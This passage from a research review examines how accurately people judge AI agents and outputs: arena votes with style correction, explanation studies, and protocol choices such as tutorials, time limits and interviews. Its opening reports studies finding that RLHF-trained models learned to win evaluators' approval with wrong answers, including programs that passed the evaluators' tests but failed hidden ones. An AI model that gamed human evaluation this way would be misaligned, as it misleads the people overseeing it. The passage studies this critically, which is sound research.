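In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three settings, while the models' correctness barely changed. Ranking the models by human approval would therefore have put the trained versions first, despite little or no real improvement.

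The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used all three minutes on the passages in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Those programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the model had become good at writing programs that passed them. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

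Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer about 87% of the questions. The model that assigned the rewards received none of the passage. Training could therefore reward plausible arguments but couldn't reliably reward correct answers. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

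Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used arena votes with the full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though they did not see the original pattern of rewards rising while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

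The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does less to weaken the finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs after training. People ranking agents face the same problem, however the agents came to write convincingly. Some later evidence is consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, while evasive and unsupported language also became more common on a shopping benchmark. But that result concerns the models' wording, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

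The critique also found that the pre-RLHF question-answering model that Wen and colleagues released picked option B 88.5% of the time. Versions that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Evaluators checking one answer at a time were unlikely to notice this fault, but counting the answers reveals it.

### Votes in public arenas

In a public arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The arena turns many such votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength s. To correct for style, researchers add terms for the differences between the two answers:

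log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + Σ γ · (difference in style feature)

Here γ measures how strongly votes are associated with a feature, such as the amount of bold text, once the model accounts for which systems wrote the answers. Arenas usually rescale the systems' strengths into points. As *RSI Arena* (2026) explains, a 100-point lead means a system should win 64% of votes against the other when their answers don't differ in style.

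LMSYS (2024), which created Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, introduced a correction to its rankings for length, headers, bold text and lists. According to the site, now called Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The corrected ranking has been the default since May 2025. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by the same site, length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers and 0.014 for bold text.

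The correction can change a model's rank a lot. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and gives these examples from its live leaderboard of 112 models in July 2026.

| Model | Rank without correction | Rank with correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
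| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |

How far a model moves in the ranking depends on what the correction includes. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. When they corrected for formatting alone, GPT-5.3 rose 18 places. When they also corrected for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, it rose 43 places, and 36 of the models moved by at least ten.

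Small preferences can have these effects because many models have similar ratings. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after correcting for other formatting. Between two equally strong models, that means winning 54% of votes instead of 50%, a gain of about 30 rating points. Part of this advantage was due to differences in length and language, and also correcting for those reduced the increase in odds to 11%.

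Models that used more formatting tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Good structure can be part of a good answer, so correcting the ranking for formatting might remove a bias, a sign of quality, or some of both.

Comparisons with outside benchmarks don't settle whether the corrections improve the ranking. Across 38 models, the uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Correcting for formatting lowered it to 0.703, and the fuller correction lowered it to 0.635. The formatting correction gave a lower correlation on all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues used, but none of the differences was conclusive. The comparison with the index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large changes in rank were improvements. A proper test would show people the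 same content with different formatting.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. The same difference in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after one message, but only 7% higher odds after two or more. Users may give less weight to presentation once they have seen more of the models' responses, or those who continue a conversation may have different requests or habits. Only about 11% of the votes came after more than one message, and even those involved far less checking than ranking an hour of research.

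### Does seeing the reasoning help?

Language models can also show the reasoning that led to an answer, or write an explanation afterwards. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people spot wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could follow but not solve. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups.

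| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(Some of the published accuracies differ by a point or so from what the acceptance rates imply.)

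Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their results support this only for one-sided explanations, and only weakly. Seeing the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and did not change how many wrong ones they accepted. People were as accurate overall with full reasoning as with arguments for and against the answer, the only condition that Palod and colleagues say genuinely helped.

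The groups are also too small for firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of around seven percentage points, even before accounting for each person making several judgments. None of the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers is much larger than that. The clearest effect is that people accepted right answers more often when shown full reasoning, by a little over two standard errors.

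People's ratings of how helpful the reasoning was poorly predicted how accurately they judged the answers. When participants said that the full reasoning had helped them understand the answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. The one-sided argument got the highest ratings for showing how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards.

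Other experiments give mixed results:

- Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Showing sources, or inconsistencies in the explanation, reduced reliance on wrong ones.
- In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about whom to trust, with and without a model's explanations. Explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the explanations gave away mostly correct answers, though, people could have gained as much by copying them.
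- *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared ways of laying out a model's reasoning, with 50 participants. The layouts that people preferred, those that helped them check answers and those that gave them the right amount of trust were not the same.

All of these experiments used short problems. A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that varied whether people could see an agent's reasoning or its own report after a long piece of work. The replication study could be adapted for this. Researchers could take a sound run and make a copy in which the code skips the key experiment but the write-up still describes it as done. One group would rank the runs with the write-ups, and another with only the code, transcripts and figures. The altered copy should always rank below the original, so the experiment would include a pair of runs whose correct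 order is known, which the 117 rankings lacked.

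## What tutorials, questionnaires, time limits and interviews do to accuracy

Falck and colleagues made researchers justify every rank they gave, while Dodge and colleagues let people rank the agents and interviewed them afterwards. Such choices could change how accurately people rank agents, even if the agents and explanations stay the same. The table compares these choices across the main studies.

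| Study and task | People | Comparison group | Training and time | Questions along the way | How people answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues: rank six game-playing agents | 10 | None | Tutorial; two hours, divided freely | Form after every game | One order at the end | Mean loss 4.0 (guessing: 11.7) |
| Koujalgi and colleagues: predict an agent's moves | 86 | No explanations | Tutorial with a practice game; fixed minutes per game | Two after each game | Named a square | 10, 3, 3 and 80 people right on the four predictions |
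| Khanna and colleagues: find faults in one agent | 65 | Early AAR/AI steps only | Tutorial; 10 to 40 minutes per decision | AAR/AI | Written reports | Recall 23.3%, against 8.0% |
| Alipour and colleagues: rank four kinds of question | 40 | No attention maps | 100 questions in 25 blocks | Map groups rated every map | An order after each block | Correlation 0.81 against 0.76, and 0.92 against 0.61 |
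| Amir and Amir: choose the better of two agents | 40 and 48 | Random clips | Tutorial and quiz; short clips | Confidence and reasons | Pairwise choices | Odds of a right choice 2.4 and 3.1 times as high |
| Huber and colleagues: choose the better of two agents | 133 | Random clips; no saliency maps | Played the game and passed quizzes | Described each agent's strategy first | Pairwise choices | Better clips helped people without maps (p = 0.014); maps had no significant effect |
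| Schuff and colleagues: rate question-answering systems | 75 | None | 25 questions each | Ratings after each question | Researchers averaged the ratings | Loss of 12 against joint-F1 for nine systems (guessing: 26.7) |
| Freitag and colleagues: rate translations | Six professionals per language pair and method | Less expert raters | Professional experience | Error marks or a seven-point scale | Researchers averaged the scores | The two professional methods agreed on 20 of 21 German pairs |
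| Falck and colleagues: rank attempts to replicate research | 20 | None | Research training | Explained the original figure first | One order, with reasons | No reference; two people's orders had a correlation of 0.30 |

Comparing the rows can't show how any one protocol choice affected accuracy, because the studies also used different agents, people and tasks. Khanna and colleagues varied the questions within a single study, and Freitag and colleagues had different kinds of rater judge the same translations. But none of the nine studies randomly gave some people a longer tutorial, more time or an interview, so the evidence on those choices comes from other experiments, few of which involved ranking.

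### Tutorials and comprehension checks

A tutorial can teach people the rules of a game, how to read a display and how to give an answer. Without one, a ranking study would partly measure how quickly people work these things out. But a thorough tutorial may make a display look easier to use than it would be for a buyer who gets no training. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give some participants a shorter tutorial.

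Researchers often add a comprehension check and drop anyone who fails it, which can remove most of their recruits. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk for six experiments on explanations written as short if–then rules. The rules described the food or medicine an imaginary alien needed, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a suitable item, check a recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact would change whether the recommendation was correct.

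After a tutorial, everyone answered three practice questions, and anyone who made a mistake got three more. The researchers kept only people who got one of the two sets completely right. They also dropped six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 people, or 41% of those recruited.

Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the check may have raised accuracy artificially, but say that it removed many people who were rushing through for the money. It could also have removed people who tried and couldn't follow the rules, and for them the explanations had failed. Suppose the people who passed got 90% of the questions right and the others would have got 60%. Accuracy among everyone recruited would then have been about 72%, rather than the 90% measured. Readers need the pass rate as well as the accuracy to know which people a result describes.

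A check can also bias the comparison between groups if it is harder for one group than for another. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people who would see saliency maps answered extra questions about them. Excluding people who fail such questions can make a useless display appear to help, because the extra questions screen only the group that sees it.

For example, suppose 70 of every 100 recruits are attentive and rank six agents with a mean loss of 3, while the other 30 are inattentive and have a mean loss of 9. A control group that keeps everyone has a mean loss of 4.8. If the extra questions remove 20 of the 30 inattentive people from the other group, its mean loss falls to 3.75, even though the display has had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same check before assigning them to groups.

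### Time limits

In pilots, Lage and colleagues asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit. Accuracy was much lower, although they give no figures. People preferred to answer as the time ran out rather than risk leaving a question blank, so some answers were presumably guesses.

In their main experiments, Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy first and speed second. More complicated explanations made people slower, but not significantly less accurate. Each additional concept the rules introduced added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. The researchers expect that a time limit would have turned these differences in speed into differences in accuracy.

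The time limit can affect whether two displays look equally good. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time if they finish reading a display, and guess if they don't. With unlimited time, a short display and a long one both give 90% accuracy. If a limit lets 70% of people finish the short display but only 30% finish the long one, accuracy falls to 78% for the short display and 62% for the long one.

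Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, cite their earlier study, which presented the same explanatory information in different orders. The effect of the order depended on how long people had to read the information.

Time also limits how much behaviour people can see when they rank agents. If someone ranked the six agents from the 2022 study only by counting wins, the same normal approximation as before implies that they would put about 1.8 of the fifteen pairs in the wrong order after one full round robin and about 1.1 after two, a drop of nearly 40%. People in that study who watched many games did make fewer mistakes, but they had chosen to watch that many, so the extra games may not be what improved their accuracy.

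Whether a study fixes the time per game or the total time can affect how many games people see. Koujalgi and colleagues fixed the time per game, so a display that took longer to read didn't reduce the number of games. With a fixed total, people would see fewer games if the display was slow to read or the questionnaire was long, as would a buyer with one afternoon to choose an agent.

A study that gives every evaluator the same time limit cannot show how many mistakes are due to haste. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge answers about passages that take fifteen minutes to read. They might have made far fewer mistakes with half an hour, but the study did not test a group with more time.

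### Questions, notes and answer forms

Questions can influence a ranking by directing people's attention. Someone who has just listed an agent's mistakes may judge it more harshly than someone who has just listed its good moves. In the study by Huber and colleagues, describing each agent's strategy first may have made people think more about the agents' goals than about their likely scores. None of the studies in the table varied the order of its questions, so they can't show how large such effects are.

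There is some evidence that the order of the sentences in an explanation matters. Munduku and Negre gave 122 people explanations of recommendations, each made of the same six sentences in one of four orders.

| How the researchers ordered the sentences | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| By what the reader had emphasised in earlier written answers | 86.5% |
| By a language model that had a profile of those answers | 73.0% |
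| By what another participant had emphasised | 66.0% |
| By what the other participants had emphasised on average | 63.9% |

These differences are large, given that changing the order added no information. However, the experiment found no reliable effect of the order on whether people accepted the recommendation. Similarly, a change that helps people understand an agent might not affect how they rank it.

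Researchers can keep detailed questions from influencing a ranking by asking for the ranking first. They can also randomise the order, as Koujalgi and colleagues did with their three tasks. Randomising stops the order from systematically favouring one group, but people who rank last have still had more practice with the displays. About a third of the 86 participants should have ranked first and about a third last, so comparing the two sets of rankings would roughly measure the effect of task order.

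Written answers also serve as notes. When participants in the 2022 ranking study were unsure what to write, the researcher told them they would keep the form and encouraged them to record anything they might want to remember. Koujalgi and colleagues also let people keep their forms, but only until the end of each task. If a group with a questionnaire ranks agents more accurately than a group without one, this may be because its members have notes to look back at. Giving the group without a questionnaire blank paper would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the notes.

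The way people enter their ranking can also cause errors. If they drag items in a list, moving a single item produces a complete order, even if they have no opinion about the rest. Suppose someone is sure which of six agents is best and which is worst, and leaves the other four as they found them. Their loss would be 0 if the list showed those four in the right order, 8 if it showed them in reverse, and 5 on average if the starting order was random. Typing numbers would let this person give ties, which would reflect their view better, but it also lets people enter the same rank twice by mistake or a rank that doesn't exist. If researchers use a draggable list, they should shuffle it for each person and ask which positions the person is unsure about.

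### Thinking aloud and interviews

Participants in the 2022 ranking study said what they were thinking as they watched the games. Psychologists have long debated whether this changes how people think. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently.

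Simply saying one's thoughts aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

If these results apply to ranking agents, thinking aloud probably had little effect on how well participants judged each game, but it may have left them time for fewer games. The written questions could have had a larger effect, because participants had to say what was good or bad and what they would change. A researcher who keeps asking "Why do you think that?" during a session may also improve the judgments they meant only to observe. The experts in the replication study might have done worse if they had not had to give a reason for every rank.

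An interview held after people submit their final answer, as in the 2022 study, can't change that answer, but it can mislead the researchers. Someone who ranked the agents by counting wins might mention a chart when asked for a reason, and the researchers might credit the chart for the accurate ranking. Researchers can check such explanations against comments made during the session and logs of what people looked at, though neither proves what people relied on.

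If people are allowed to revise their ranking after the interview, the interview becomes part of the protocol. Researchers should then record the rankings before and after it and compare their losses. They would also need a group that reconsiders its rankings without an interview, because people may correct mistakes just by taking a second look.

### What people judge, and what the comparison is

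Even a careful protocol can measure the wrong thing. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two common ways of evaluating explanations: asking people to predict what an AI system will decide (a proxy task), and asking them which system they trusted or preferred. Neither reliably predicted how well people made actual decisions with a system's help.

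Ranking can also be a proxy task. It resembles a buyer's decision more closely than predicting an agent's next square does, but total ranking loss counts mistakes that a buyer may not care about. In the 2022 study, participants P07 and P08 both had a loss of 4, but P08 ranked the best agent first and made mistakes only among the bottom three, while P07 ranked the second-best agent first. Researchers interested in purchases could therefore also report how good each person's first choice was.

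Asking people which agent they prefer can produce a different ranking from asking which performs best. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people worked with several agents and preferred those that took account of what their human partner was doing over those that only maximised performance, apparently because they wanted to make a meaningful contribution. A researcher who used these preferences to measure skill would rank the agents wrongly.

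Questionnaires can be more informative if researchers check them against performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a questionnaire based on a study of 286 people, which compared several kinds of explanation with a control group that saw none. The questionnaire's scores correlated with measures of how people and agents worked together. That correlation doesn't guarantee that the questionnaire will identify the display that helps people most in a different setting.

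The comparison group also determines what a study can show. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decisionmaking* (2021) compared people who made decisions alone, people who saw an AI system's prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. Seeing the prediction tended to improve people's accuracy, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. Comparing only the first and last groups could have made the prediction's benefit look like an effect of the explanation.

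Even the right comparison can mislead if people try harder, or feel more confident, just because they have been given something to read. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) proposes dealing with this by using a placebo explanation, which sounds relevant but contains no new information. The researchers tested this by teaching chess tactics to people recruited online. When someone made a mistake in a practice puzzle, a program recommended a move. One group got only the recommendation. The placebo group also read a comment such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third group read a real explanation, for example that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Everyone then attempted test puzzles without help.

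| Extra text | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test, people who had read useful explanations scored significantly higher than the placebo group (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than people who had read no explanations. During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanations (p = 0.024). If that result is real, even uninformative text can affect performance, which is the reason for using a placebo.

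However, these p-values are probably too small. The researchers seem to have treated every puzzle as a separate observation, although the 208 test attempts they analysed came from 70 people. They also removed attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which cut the number of test-takers from 97 to 70. If explanations affect who finishes, removing these attempts can distort the comparison.

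The score itself is hard to interpret, because it combines speed with the number of moves:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Someone who solves a puzzle in two moves and 32 seconds scores 0.125, the same as someone who takes four moves and 16 seconds. A person who tries moves quickly until one works can therefore score as high as someone who found the right moves on the first try.

Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with any explanation than with none, but found no significant difference. They also predicted that people would find the placebo and the useful explanations equally satisfying, and they count the lack of a significant difference between the two as support. With only 32 and 35 people answering, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

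A placebo for the tic-tac-toe study could be a chart in the usual layout that marks only the squares the agent took, which people can already see on the board. Random scores would be a worse choice because they could mislead people. Comparing the two charts would show whether the real chart's content helps. The study would still need a group with no chart, because a buyer also needs to know whether having the chart is better than spending the same time watching games.

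### A design for testing one choice

Researchers could test whether the AAR/AI questions help people rank agents more than notes alone do. They would make several sets of six mutated agents, give everyone the same tutorial and comprehension check, and randomly assign everyone who passed to two groups. After every game, one group would answer the questions on paper and the other would get a blank sheet. Both groups would see the same displays, keep their notes and have two hours in total, including writing time. The main outcome would be the total ranking loss of each person's final order.

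The researchers could reduce the effect of lucky and unlucky games by matching each person in one group with someone in the other. Both would judge the same agents, and whenever they chose the same pairing of agents, they would see the same recorded games. The recordings would differ between matched pairs of people, so that one unusual game couldn't mislead everyone.

Participants should also earn a bonus that shrinks with each point of loss. In their pilot, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for puzzles solved without a mistake, and found that people lost motivation after the first error. Paying only for perfect rankings could have the same effect, since just two of the ten people in the 2022 study ranked the agents perfectly.

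The number of people needed depends on how much losses vary and how small an improvement the researchers want to detect. With the misprinted loss corrected, the ten losses in the 2022 study have a standard deviation of about 2.5. A natural target is an improvement as large as the one from watching two round robins instead of one, which removes about 0.7 wrongly ordered pairs. The participants' rankings had 1.9 points of loss for each such pair, so the target is about 1.3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group needs

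n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 1.3² ≈ 58 people.

A sample of ten people gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.6, but the top of that range is unlikely because even random guessing gives only 3.5. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Improvement to detect | People per group if the standard deviation is 1.7 | If it is 2.5 | If it is 3.5 |
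|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 45 | 98 | 192 |
| 1.3 points | 27 | 58 | 114 |
| 2 points | 11 | 25 | 48 |

With 58 people in each group, the study's 116 participants would cost $2,320 before bonuses, at the $20 each that Dodge and colleagues paid. If the two groups had the same mean loss, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.9 points either side of zero. The researchers could then conclude that the questions are unlikely to help as much as doubling the number of games.

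Helping people use explanations was one reason for developing AAR/AI, but this design wouldn't test whether the questions do that. To test it, the researchers would need to have half of each group work without the displays, then compare how much the questions helped people with and without displays. Detecting a 1.3-point difference between those two benefits would require four times as many people, or 464 in all.
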